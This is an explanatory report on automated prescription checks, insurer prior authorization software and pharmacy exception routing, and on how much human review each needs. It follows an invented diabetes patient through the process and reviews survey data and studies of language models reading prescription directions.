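# Human override and oversight of automated medication and coverage decisions

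## What do automated systems decide about prescriptions and insurance coverage?

Automated medication and coverage decisions are decisions that software makes, or helps to make, about a patient's drugs or an insurer's payment for care. In the United States, software checks electronic prescriptions for safety problems, sends the insurer's payment decision to the pharmacy within seconds, and increasingly screens the requests that doctors must submit before an insurer will cover a treatment. Human oversight means that a person can see what the software did, examine the patient's case and change the result. How much oversight a decision needs depends on what the software did, which varies a good deal between steps.

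Most coverage disputes concern prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before the plan covers a drug or service. It is one form of utilization review, in which the insurer assesses whether care is covered and medically necessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organization, describes reviews before care, during it (concurrent review, for instance of a hospital stay) and after it (retrospective review, often when the bill arrives). For the insurer to pay, care must be medically necessary for the individual patient. Insurers also refuse some care for reasons other than medical necessity, such as when a plan excludes a service for everyone.

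### One prescription, from the doctor's screen to the appeal

Joan Pruitt, an invented patient, is 59 and has type 2 diabetes. She takes glipizide, a tablet that lowers blood sugar. Three years ago, at a different clinic and with a different insurer, she tried metformin, the usual first drug for her condition, and stopped because it gave her constant diarrhea. Her new doctor now prescribes semaglutide, a weekly injection.

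Before the doctor sends the prescription, the prescribing program checks the new drug against Joan's recorded allergies and current medicines. It displays an alert that taking semaglutide with glipizide can lower blood sugar too much. The doctor already plans to halve the glipizide dose, so she dismisses the alert, enters a reason and sends the prescription.

The pharmacy's program runs a similar check. The pharmacy then sends a claim to the pharmacy benefit manager (PBM), the company that handles drug claims for Joan's insurer. The PBM's reply contains two messages. The first repeats the warning about glipizide and is a soft edit, which the pharmacist can clear with a reason code. The second is that semaglutide needs prior authorization. This is a hard edit, which stops the claim until the insurer acts.

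Pharmacists often say that they "override" a soft edit, and doctors say the same of an alert. These are bypasses, in which a person (or a program) skips a safety check. In a strict override, a person replaces the system's output with their own decision, as when a reviewer approves a drug that the software had marked for denial. The two need separate counts because frequent bypasses may mean only that most alerts are useless, while frequent overrides mean that people and software disagree about the outcome. Lawyers have also used the word for the reverse case, in which a machine's output displaces a person's judgment. A class action against UnitedHealthcare, which KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes for Kansas legislators, alleges that the insurer relied on an AI model in "overriding" doctors' judgments.

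Joan's prescription is now a pharmacy exception, meaning that a coverage, safety, data or supply problem prevents it from being filled normally. It joins a queue with early refills, prescriptions that lack a date of birth, and drugs that the wholesaler cannot deliver. Software may sort this queue, settle some cases and escalate the others to a person. Hospitals can bypass such queues with auto-verification, in which preset rules release a medication order without a pharmacist reviewing it first.

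Next, an assistant in the doctor's office fills in the insurer's prior authorization form, perhaps with a program that pulls facts from the chart. DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025), which draws on an annual industry survey, reports that 39% of medical providers use AI for drug prior authorization, although that figure appears to cover only the roughly one quarter of providers that use AI at all. In Joan's case, the program reads only the clinic's own records. The note about metformin is in the other clinic's files, and her new insurer has never paid for a metformin prescription.

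The insurer covers semaglutide only for people who have tried metformin first, a condition known as step therapy. Its software looks for a diabetes diagnosis and a metformin claim, finds only the diagnosis, and sends the request to a reviewer with a short summary and a suggested denial. Real systems share parts of this design. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, covers a survey for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together. One insurer said its model either approved a request or sent it for ordinary human review, and that it did not intend the model to be used for denials. Another said its PBM vendor runs machine-learning models on every request, but a person makes any denial. The law partly determines who may issue a denial,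 and the rules differ by state and type of plan.

The reviewer reads the summary, sees no mention of metformin and signs the denial. Insurers and regulators call this an adverse determination, which is a decision to deny, reduce or end coverage, usually on grounds of medical necessity. The signature records formal approval but doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the chart. The denial is wrong even though every program worked as designed, because the fact that would have changed it never reached the file. KFF lists missing information as one way that even purely administrative uses of AI can lead to incorrect decisions.

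After the denial letter goes out, Joan or her doctor can appeal. KFF describes software tools, some free and some paid, that turn a patient's records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines into an appeal letter. Joan's appeal includes the old clinic's note, and a second reviewer reverses the denial and the plan pays. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), reports that patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because patients find the insurers' letters hard to understand. The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, therefore covers a small, self-selected group and doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong.

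### Rules, predictions and generated text

This software includes three different technologies that fail in different ways, though people tend to call all of it AI in public debate.

The oldest automated systems follow fixed rules, with each condition written in advance by a programmer or a pharmacist. For example, a rule might approve a request if the chart shows type 2 diabetes and the plan has paid for metformin in the past year. These systems typically check a request against criteria, which is enough for most of what happens at the pharmacy counter in Joan's case. The same facts always produce the same answer, and anyone with access to the rules can find out why. Simple rules can still cause harm. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk, by an automatic process, without assessing medical necessity for each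 patient. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The case ended in a settlement and a fund for the people affected.

Predictive models estimate an unknown quantity from patterns in past cases. In coverage work, the quantity may be the chance that a request meets the criteria, the number of days a patient will need in a rehabilitation hospital, or the odds that an appeal would succeed. These models can lack relevant data. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) gives the example that tools for assessing when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about the patient's support at home. The models also provide little information about what drove a particular result, so doctors have little basis for contesting it.

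Insurers and medical offices use or plan to use language models to extract facts from scanned records, summarize clinical notes, and draft requests, denial letters and appeals. One insurer in the NAIC survey described a tool that extracts information from scanned documents for a clinician, who must review and edit the output. A language model's typical error is a fluent statement with no basis in the record, and Mello and colleagues doubt that hurried claims staff without clinical training will reliably notice such errors.

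A working product often chains the three together. A language model might read Joan's old chart and extract "metformin, stopped, diarrhea," and a fixed rule might then count that as a completed trial of the drug. If the model leaves out "stopped," the rule still runs correctly but on wrong information, and an audit of the rule alone won't find the error.

### What role the software has

For oversight, the effect of a system's output matters more than the kind of technology that produces it. A system can inform, giving a person facts to use in making the decision. It can recommend an answer, which has no effect until a person adopts it. It can decide subject to review, in which case its answer takes effect unless someone changes it. Or it can decide alone, with no person routinely looking at the individual case.

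| Point in Joan's case | What the software does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's safety check | Displays an interaction alert | Informs |
| Pharmacy claim, soft edit | Stops the claim until the pharmacist enters a reason code | Decides subject to review |
| Pharmacy claim, hard edit | Stops the claim, and the pharmacist cannot clear it | Decides alone, until the insurer acts |
| Exception queue | Ranks cases and proposes a next step | Recommends |
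| Prior authorization, had the criteria been met | Approves the request | Decides alone |
| Prior authorization, criteria not met | Summarizes the file and suggests a denial | Recommends |
| Appeal | Drafts a letter for the doctor to edit | Recommends |

The insurer's approve-or-escalate model decides alone when it approves a request and passes the request to a human reviewer when it does not. The reviewer then starts out knowing that the software could not approve it. This can bias the review through anchoring, the pull of the first information seen on later judgment, or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should lead to a different decision. Mello and colleagues worry in particular that a generated summary gives reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. If reviewers nearly always accept a suggested denial without opening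 the chart, the software is in practice making the decision, even if the insurer's policy calls it a recommendation.

State regulators tried to measure automation in the NAIC survey, which asked insurers what share of their AI algorithms fell under automation (no human intervention on execution), augmentation (the model suggests an answer and a person decides), support (the model only supplies information) or "other." Of 84 insurers, 54 put full automation at zero and another 21 put it at 5%. These low figures are weak evidence that people make most decisions, because they are shares of algorithms rather than decisions. An insurer with one automatic approval model among twenty would answer 5% even if that model decided most of its requests. The question also covered every use from marketing to fraud detection, and 14 insurers placed everything under "other." One respondent called it "very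 poorly worded" and asked whether to count decisions by number or by impact, which seems a fair complaint.

### How widely insurers use AI

The NAIC survey, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025 (NAIC, 2025), is still the main source on how common these systems are. Sixteen states required responses from insurers that either did business in at least one of those states and collected more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023, or held a significant share of a market there. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 (84%) said they used AI for at least one purpose.

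Mello and colleagues give the commonly quoted figures for particular tasks: 37% of insurers using AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding whether and how much to pay on a claim) and 56% for utilization management broadly defined. DeFrain and colleagues' published counts suggest that these percentages include insurers that had not yet started using AI for these tasks.

| Task | AI already in production | Planned within a year | Both, as a share of 93 insurers |
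|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 16 | 37% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 10 | 44% |
| Utilization management | 42 (45%) | 10 | 56% |

All three sums match the quoted figures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. On this reading, about a fifth of the insurers were using AI for prior authorization at the time of the survey. But elsewhere in the same survey, 29 insurers said they already had AI in production to review prior authorizations for approval in the individual market alone, which contradicts a total of 18. The regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 29% in production for prior authorization, which fits 18 of the 62 insurers that had or planned such a system. Roughly a fifth to a third of large insurers is about as precise an estimate as these answers allow.

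Of the 76 insurers in the survey that sold individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 9 to review them for denial. Only 4 had a denial tool in production. Of the 52 insurers using or considering AI for approvals, 49 named outpatient medical care as a use and 25 named outpatient prescriptions. The preference for approvals makes sense, since most requests are approved anyway. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy.

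The survey's definition of AI and its scope limit what can be inferred from it. The definition included ordinary regression models, as Humphreys points out, but excluded fixed rules, so the 84% covers some fairly old statistical methods but not the edits that stopped Joan's claim. The survey also covered only individual, group and student policies that the insurer itself underwrites. It excluded Medicare Advantage, as well as the self-funded employer plans that, according to KFF, cover most workers with insurance through their jobs.

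Newer figures are based on much less evidence. In DataSpring's survey from the summer of 2025, 44% of medical plans used AI in prior authorization transactions and 78% used it for processing prior authorization requests. The survey apparently included only about nine medical plans, since every percentage reported for them is a multiple of one ninth, and DataSpring calls the findings directional. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*, a trade report from Insurance Business, covers another industry survey, in which 72% of payer respondents said that clinical recommendations should always require human review and 60% said the same of appeals. Neither survey shows how often a person now examines a case before a denial.

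### Who bears a wrong approval, and who a wrong denial

When an insurer wrongly approves coverage, it loses money, and premiums eventually rise for everyone in the plan. The patient may also receive treatment that doesn't help. Because the insurer bears the financial loss, it has a reason to review the paid claim later, and it has the data and authority to do so. In the NAIC survey, 42 insurers had AI in production for detecting fraud, more than twice the 18 that reported it for prior authorization.

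When a prescription is wrongly approved, the patient bears the consequences. Suppose Joan's doctor had not planned to cut the glipizide, and both the doctor and the pharmacist had bypassed the warning out of habit. Joan might then collapse from low blood sugar, and emergency room staff would discover the error if they connected her collapse with the new prescription.

A wrong denial leaves far less evidence. The patient goes without the drug, pays for it herself or waits, and the insurer's system holds a closed request with no claim attached. Most of what is known about the harm comes from surveys. In a KFF survey of patients with denied claims, cited in Carroll's (2025) slides for the American Medical Association (AMA), 26% had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, 24% saw their health decline and 55% paid more than they had expected. In the *AMA Survey*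 (2026) of 1,000 practicing physicians, 26% reported that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, and 79% reported that patients abandon treatment over authorization problems. The AMA figures are shares of physicians, not of requests, and they rely on memory. The association also campaigns against prior authorization. Neither survey separates denials that began with software from those that began with a person. The results make it hard to believe that wrong denials are mostly an inconvenience, but they don't show how common serious harm is.

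The insurer also has less incentive to avoid wrong denials than wrong approvals, because a wrong denial that nobody appeals saves it money, at least in the short run. Norman and Tahir report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that executives of nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts in 2026 that using AI in coverage decisions would help save money. Part of the saving could come from faster approvals, which cut staff time. But many predictive models also learn from past decisions, and Mello and colleagues warn that such models can treat old denials as evidence of what was appropriate. If Joan gives up after the first letter, her file enters the training data as a correct denial, and the model becomes slightly more likely to deny the next patient whose metformin history is in another clinic's records.

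## Which pharmacy exceptions can software settle, and which need a pharmacist or prescriber?

Software can safely settle a pharmacy exception when the fact that resolves it is already on record and someone has decided in advance what should follow from that fact. Many exceptions don't meet these conditions, because nobody recorded the fact or because two competent people could judge the case differently. A case also needs to reach someone with the authority to resolve it, or it will be delayed. A pharmacist can decide whether to dispense a drug, but usually only the prescriber can change the prescription, and only the insurer or its PBM can change what the plan pays for.

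### The main kinds of exception

Missing or conflicting data cause the simplest exceptions, though conflicts are harder to settle than missing data. When a prescription for Joan Pruitt lacks her date of birth, software can copy it from her pharmacy profile if her name, address and phone number match, and pharmacy staff can confirm the match. But if the drug field lists a 5 mg tablet and the prescriber's note specifies 10 mg, the data don't show which dose the prescriber meant. The prescriber has to answer, because software that picks one may put the wrong dose on the label.

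A "refill too soon" rejection is based mostly on arithmetic. The PBM's software compares the days since the last fill with the days that fill should have lasted. It can also check whether a newer prescription raised the dose, which would explain why the tablets ran out early, but not whether the patient left a bottle in a hotel room. Depending on the plan, the pharmacist clears the rejection with a code or asks the insurer to clear it. Automatic refusal can leave someone without insulin for days, and automatic approval can hide that a patient is taking twice the prescribed dose.

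Quantity limits cap how much of a drug a plan covers in a given period. Suppose the plan covers 30 tablets a month and the doctor prescribes two 10 mg tablets a day. Software can find that one 20 mg tablet gives the same daily dose within the limit, and can draft the change for the prescriber to approve. If the patient needs the larger quantity, the insurer must grant an exception. Cutting the quantity to 30 without changing the directions is a dangerous shortcut, because the patient then runs out halfway through the month.

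The pharmacist cannot waive prior authorization or step therapy. Software can look for the diagnosis, laboratory results and earlier drug claims that the plan's criteria require, the prescriber supplies whatever is missing, and the insurer decides. A misrouted request may sit in the pharmacy's queue when only the doctor's office can complete it, or be denied because of a gap in the record, as Joan's was.

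For drug interaction and dose alerts, software can confirm that both drugs are on the patient's list. With a recent test result, it can also confirm that a dose is too high for someone with poor kidney function. It can't determine whether the doctor has already dealt with the risk, as Joan's doctor did by planning to halve the glipizide. The pharmacist may clear the alert, call the prescriber or decline to dispense. Letting software clear these alerts removes one of the last checks before the patient takes the drug, but sending every alert to a person produces so many that people stop reading them.

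Directions such as "take as directed" or a half-legible "1–2 tabs" need interpretation before anyone can print a label. Software can expand standard abbreviations and propose a full sentence, but if the text has two plausible readings, the prescriber has to choose. A misreading affects more than most errors do because the label, the dose check and the next refill date all depend on the directions.

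Opioid limits and suspected misuse are the hardest cases. Software can add up a patient's doses across prescriptions and count the prescribers and pharmacies involved, but it cannot measure pain and often has no record of a cancer diagnosis that would exempt the patient from the limit. The prescriber, the plan and the pharmacist share authority over these decisions. Wrongly releasing a prescription can contribute to an overdose, and wrongly stopping one can put a patient on long-term opioids into withdrawal.

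### A rule for deciding what to escalate

One way to route these cases is to compare expected losses. Let p be the chance that the automatic resolution is wrong, L the harm if it is, and c the cost of having a person review the case, including the cost of the delay. The system should escalate when

p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that software gets 0.5% of one type of exception wrong and a review costs $8. If an error would do $5,000 worth of harm, the expected loss is 0.005 × $5,000 = $25, which is more than the cost of a review, so a person should review the case. If an error would cost only $40, perhaps for a wasted trip and a new label, the expected loss is $0.20 and the software should settle it. The expected loss equals the cost of a review when the harm from an error is L = c/p = $8/0.005 = $1,600.

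The simple rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only a share r of them, the review is worth r × p × L. With r = 0.5, reviewing the $5,000 case is worth $12.50, which is still more than the $8 it costs. But reviewing a case with L = $2,500, which the simple rule would escalate, is worth only $6.25. That is a better reason to improve the software or the review than to let the errors through.

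The error rate p is hard to measure. If auditors check 600 automatic resolutions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.5% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked). When an error costs $5,000, automation saves money only if p is below 0.16%, and showing that would take nearly 1,900 checks with no errors. A low average can also hide a high error rate in one subgroup. If one prescription in twenty is handwritten, a program that misreads a tenth of those and makes no mistakes on typed ones has an average error rate of 0.5%.

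Any dollar value for a stroke or a week of untreated pain is a convention. The insurer pays for the reviewer, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. An insurer that counts only its own losses in L will therefore automate refusals that it would escalate if L included everyone's losses.

The cost c of reviewing a case also depends on how many other cases go to the same person. A pharmacist who needs five minutes per case can review 96 in an eight-hour day. If the rule sends her 120 a day, 24 wait overnight after the first day, and the backlog reaches 120 after five days. c then includes that wait. For a patient who has run out of insulin, the wait may be worse than the error the review is meant to prevent. A pharmacy therefore has to consider the rest of the queue when it sets the threshold for one type of exception.

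### Hard and soft edits for opioids in Medicare

Medicare's drug plans, known as Part D, provide the clearest public example of such routing. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, expects the plans to check opioid claims before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. The checks use morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which convert different opioids to a common scale, so 60 mg of oxycodone a day counts as 90 MME. *Medicare Part D Opioid Policies*, a CMS guide for pharmacists, sets out five of these checks, called edits.

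| Edit | Trigger | Type | What can clear it at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care coordination | 90 MME a day or more across all opioid prescriptions | Soft | Consultation with the prescriber, or a known exemption |
| First opioid supply | More than 7 days' supply for a patient with no recent opioid fill | Hard | A known exemption, or evidence that the patient already takes opioids |
| High dose (optional for plans) | 200 MME a day or more | Hard | A known exemption |
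| Opioid with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) | Use of both at the same time | Soft | The pharmacist's own safety review |
| Duplicate long-acting opioids | Use of more than one at the same time | Soft | The pharmacist's own safety review |

The exemptions cover people in long-term care facilities, hospice or palliative care, and those with cancer pain or sickle cell disease. According to CMS's *Contract Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Part D Opioid Safety Edits* (2026), a memo to the plans, pharmacists should be able to clear even a hard edit at the counter if they know the patient is exempt. So hard and soft edits differ less than their names suggest. A pharmacist can clear a soft edit by using their own judgment or calling the doctor, but can clear a hard edit only when a specific fact means the limit doesn't apply. Otherwise, the plan must decide.

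CMS calls the pharmacist's entry an "override code" even when the pharmacist has carried out the check by consulting the prescriber. The claim looks the same if the pharmacist bypassed the check and entered the code out of habit. The only other record may be a brief note, because CMS asks plans to keep documentation light (for example, the date, the prescriber's name and whether the prescriber confirmed the dose).

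A patient who has taken opioids for ten years can look like a first-time user after changing plans, because the first-supply edit checks for recent opioid claims and the new plan has none. The pharmacy's records often show the earlier fills, and the memo asks plans to remind pharmacists that they can clear the edit in this situation. Joan's metformin history was missing for the same reason, but nobody at her insurer had the old records available.

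CMS describes the edits as prompts for a safety review, and says plans should not use them as prescribing limits or as a substitute for clinical judgment. According to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Formulary-Level Opioid Point-of-Sale (POS) Safety Edits* (2024), once the prescriber attests that the dose or supply is intended and medically necessary, the plan should allow it, unless the drug is subject to other approved restrictions. The plan can't use the edit to demand a referral to a pain specialist or a signed pain contract. In urgent cases, it must decide within 24 hours of receiving the prescriber's supporting statement. The FAQ document doesn't have the force of law, although some of the regulations it explains do.

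CMS says that a pharmacist may use clinical judgment to refuse to dispense a prescription even after the prescriber has confirmed the dose. If the prescription triggered an opioid edit, the patient must receive a written notice after a refusal about requesting a coverage decision, and CMS expects the plan to help find another pharmacy.

### Risk scores for controlled drugs

Besides these edits, pharmacists may see a score that estimates the patient's risk of overdose. State prescription drug monitoring programs keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and many display scores from NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of 54 US programs have adopted NarxCare.

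*Explain the Overdose Risk Score*, a guide from Nevada's prescription monitoring program, describes a scale from 000 to 999, based on a study of 1,687 unintentional overdose deaths in Ohio in 2014. The guide says the risk of death roughly doubles with every 100 points, but the odds in its table rise more slowly. Relative to people scoring below 200, the odds are 10 times as high in the 201–300 band and 329 times as high in the 901–990 band, while doubling with each of the seven steps between those bands would make them 1,280 times as high.

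These relative figures can be misleading. If 1 in 100,000 people in the lowest band died of an overdose in a year (an illustrative rate), the top band's rate would be about 1 in 300, and more than 99% of people in that band would not die of an overdose that year. A pharmacist who sees only a score of 920 cannot tell the absolute risk from it.

Independent evidence on the accuracy of NarxCare's scores is limited and not encouraging. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the model from the company's published description and tested it on California's monitoring data and a national set of insurance claims. The company reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three in four flagged patients had the predicted outcome. The rebuilt models reached between 0.01 and 0.32. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the company's model predicts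 overdose deaths, while the rebuilt ones predicted treatment for opioid addiction or a recorded opioid-related harm. Wang and colleagues' stronger point is that nobody outside the company can find out why the results differ. They don't claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong.

The scores' effect on what pharmacists do is less clear. *Automated opioid risk scores*, a paper on the ethics of these systems, notes that the score is meant to inform a pharmacist's decision about whether to give a patient access to opioids. Elizabeth Chiarello, a sociologist, interviewed 118 pharmacists in six states and concluded that monitoring databases encourage pharmacists to view patients with suspicion and refuse to treat them, according to Pain News Network's *Are Rx Drug Databases ‘Trojan Horses’ for Law Enforcement?* The outlet campaigns for pain patients, and her finding concerns the databases as a whole,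 not the scores specifically. The most direct account of a score leading to a refusal involves a nurse practitioner. A patient in Indiana recalled him saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics," according to a KFF Health News report reprinted in Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, reports that building the databases into medical records can reduce risky combinations of opioids and benzodiazepines. It also warns that a single score can lead clinicians to react to a label instead of examining the history behind it. The score only provides information, so any refusal is formally the pharmacist's own decision. This also leaves the patient with fewer remedies, because CMS's instruction about written notices applies when a prescription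 triggers an opioid edit and appears not to cover a refusal based only on a score.

### Automatic approval from the medical record

Automation has gone furthest in prior authorization for drugs, and one of the largest projects doesn't use AI. Surescripts, which runs an electronic prescription network, built a system that starts when the doctor signs the prescription. It pulls the diagnosis, laboratory values and drug history from the medical record and sends them to the pharmacy benefit manager, whose criteria determine whether the plan approves the drug.

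*Automating prior authorization without AI* (Myshko, 2026) gives company-reported results from a pilot with Cleveland Clinic, Fairview Health Services and the PBM Optum Rx. Approvals took 18 seconds, denials fell by 11% and appeals by 17%, and prescribers abandoned 4% of requests, down from 22%. The program has since expanded to 20 health systems.

Surescripts qualifies these figures on its own page. The 18 seconds is the median for approvals "when all criteria are met," so it excludes requests the system could not approve. The 11% is a relative reduction in denials for lack of information, so it could mean a fall from 10% of requests to 8.9%. The drop in abandonment comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Optum's claim of 88% fewer appeals for drugs in the program, which Myshko also reports, is hard to reconcile with the 17% unless the two companies counted different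 things.

None of these figures comes from an independent evaluation. Cleveland Clinic's *Automated Data Retrieval Expedites Prior Authorization Process* is the closest to an outside check, but the clinic was a partner in the pilot. After the system's launch in April 2024, it automatically approved 27% of 1,567 prescriptions for GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Joan's semaglutide. Surescripts' chief medical information officer, Andrew Mellin, told Myshko that the overall approval rate was 34%. Both figures seem inconsistent with the company's claim that the product "eliminates the prior authorization process for most requests." Requests that qualify do seem to be approved faster, but on these numbers roughly two-thirds still go through the old process.

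The best feature of the design is how it handles requests whose evidence it can't verify. Mellin says the system marks the evidence as insufficient and returns the request to the process the clinic used before, rather than denying it. Cleveland Clinic describes this as all or nothing: if the criteria need five items and the system retrieves four, staff complete the form by hand.

This is why automating approvals differs from automating refusals. An approval needs positive evidence for every criterion, so a gap in the record leaves the request undecided, whereas a system that refuses automatically treats the gap as a failed criterion. Under the Surescripts design, Joan's missing metformin record would have sent her request back to the clinic, where someone could have asked her about it. L is also larger for refusals, because a wrong one withholds treatment, and p is harder to measure, because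 wrong refusals rarely come to light.

Automatic approvals still need checking because they establish that the plan will pay, not that the drug is safe for the patient. They also depend on an accurate chart. Cleveland Clinic began requiring prescribers to link a diagnosis to each prescription, which speeds approval, but a hurried doctor could enter the wrong diagnosis and still satisfy the criteria. Automatic approval mainly benefits patients with complete records, so someone like Joan is more likely to wait.

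### Language models for directions and prescription checks

Language models are well suited to handling unclear directions, and Amazon Pharmacy did the best-known early work. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly employed by Amazon, describes a model trained on 1,000 expert-annotated directions to extract the dose, frequency and similar elements. Fixed pharmacy rules then assembled these elements into a label. In the live pharmacy, near misses (errors that staff caught before the drug reached the patient) fell by 33%.

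Research since then has shown the value of letting software leave some directions unanswered. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures* (Haaker, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared five programs on about 29,800 directions for heart failure drugs, with 30% held back for testing. GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, extracted 7,051 daily doses correctly and 179 incorrectly. RxSig, a rule-based program written by one of the researchers, extracted 6,845 correctly and 71 incorrectly. RxSig makes fewer errors because it gives no dose when a direction contains a number its rules don't cover. GPT-4o gave a dose for nearly every direction, and it turned "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg)" into 25 mg a day, apparently by halving a dose that was already for half a tablet.

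RxSig would send several hundred extra directions to a person for review and avoid 108 wrong doses. At the illustrative $8 per review, each wrong dose avoided would cost less than $50, which looks cheap for heart failure drugs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but the comparison between answering everything and leaving some cases to a person would still apply.

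A confidence score is meant to estimate p for each case separately. In *Automatic Posology Structuration*, Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025) tested this on 129 French dosage directions. Their older system, which combined a small language model with hand-written rules, got every field right in 85% of cases, and a specially trained version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 84%. When the older system's confidence fell below 0.8, the researchers sent the direction to Gemini and kept whichever answer scored higher. Accuracy rose to 91%, a gain of only about eight directions, so the improvement could easily be smaller or larger in practice. About twelve directions were still wrong. In one case Gemini read two capsules "in the morning and in the evening" as two capsules once a day. A 9% error rate is far too high for printing labels without a pharmacist.

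Errors can also come from the software that processes a language model's output. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested small models that read prescriptions on a phone. Among correctly named drugs, a matching step that ran after the model caused seven of the eight dosing errors. That step searched the 50 characters on either side of a drug's name and sometimes reached the next line. Atorvastatin once a day became twice a day because the search picked up metformin's directions. A larger model found more of the drugs on typed sheets but none of the 45 on handwritten ones. Testing the language model alone would have missed the matching errors, so any estimate of p has to cover every step from the prescription to the label.

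Other studies use language models to support a pharmacist's full check of a prescription. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 past outpatient prescriptions, 62 of which contained a problem. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other saw warnings from a model that ran on the hospital's own server and drew on official package inserts. The pharmacists found 55% of the problem prescriptions when working alone and 98% with the model, and took about half as long with it.

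The results were much less impressive in Singapore. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists 40 invented hospital cases containing 91 errors. Pharmacists using a large language model identified 61% of the errors, while pharmacists alone identified 46%, but the differences between the model alone, the pharmacists alone and the two together were not statistically significant. Using the model seems to have reduced detection of dosing errors from 52% to 43%.

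The two studies probably differ so much because their tasks did. Most of the errors in Shanghai were drugs that didn't match the recorded diagnosis, which a model can check against a package insert. The Singapore patients had a median of 13 medication orders each, and finding the errors often meant weighing one illness against another. The Shanghai sample also contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so it provides no evidence that the model can detect them. Exam-style tests can't supply that evidence, because an exam case normally comes with the facts needed to solve it. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) is one such test, using 100 prescriptions from a pharmacists' skills competition.

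Liu and colleagues' model would also produce a longer queue in an ordinary pharmacy than their results suggest. In their sample, 29% of prescriptions had a problem, and about 80% of the model's warnings were right. They calculate that if only 5% had a problem, about 35% of warnings would be right. For every 1,000 prescriptions, a pharmacist would work through roughly 50 real problems and 95 false alarms. They also warn that busy pharmacists may barely look at the prescriptions the model doesn't flag, and recommend regular audits of those.

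## What happens when a prescription is approved without a person checking it first?

Some prescriptions take effect before any pharmacist or doctor reviews them. Many hospitals use preset rules to release routine orders, nurses can take emergency drugs from a cabinet before a pharmacist sees the order, and Utah is testing an AI system that may later renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. There is little evidence on safety, considering how common some of these practices are. The number of errors a study finds also depends heavily on what the researchers count as an error.

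### Hospital auto-verification

Auto-verification lets a nurse give a drug without the pharmacist's review that normally follows a doctor's order. Hospitals use it mainly in emergency departments and similar areas, where a doctor is on hand while staff prepare and give the drug. Babcock and Nelson's poster, *Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders*, cites a 2019 survey in which about 62% of hospitals used it. The poster also describes the rules at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where they both work.

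Vanderbilt's software always releases certain items, including contrast agents for imaging, infant formula and unchanged dialysis orders. It also releases orders in selected areas that keep their own drug stock, such as the emergency department. In the adult and psychiatric hospitals, any of three conditions blocks the release: a high-importance safety warning, a drug record marked for manual or double checking, or a drug on an exclusion list, which includes most antibiotics. For example, the software would normally release an emergency order for a nausea drug, but if the patient's chart listed an allergy to the drug, the warning would send the order to a pharmacist.

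In September 2021, 401 alerts stopped orders from being auto-verified at Vanderbilt. Of these, 187 concerned drug allergies and 88 duplicate orders. The rules rely on the chart, so an unrecorded allergy would not have stopped an order from being auto-verified. Babcock and Nelson also looked for auto-verified orders that a doctor withdrew and entered again, which can mean the order was for the wrong patient, and found none that month.

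The largest study of errors in orders that no pharmacist reviewed covers a year of orders in a pediatric emergency department. Todd, Thompson and Russell (2020), in *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders*, found that 32,928 of 46,185 orders (71%) skipped pharmacist review. They counted a dose as a potential error if it was more than 20% above or below the standard range for the child's age or weight. Of the orders that skipped review, 676 met this definition. But 569 of those were orders for ondansetron, a nausea drug, which met it mostly because doctors had rounded the dose down to 4 mg. The researchers attributed these to differences in practice and set them aside.

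Of the orders that skipped review, 107 (about 0.3%) were potentially wrong: 75 overdoses, 21 underdoses, 6 wrong formulations and 5 orders for the wrong patient. Of the 96 overdoses and underdoses, 49 were near misses and 47 reached children without evident harm.

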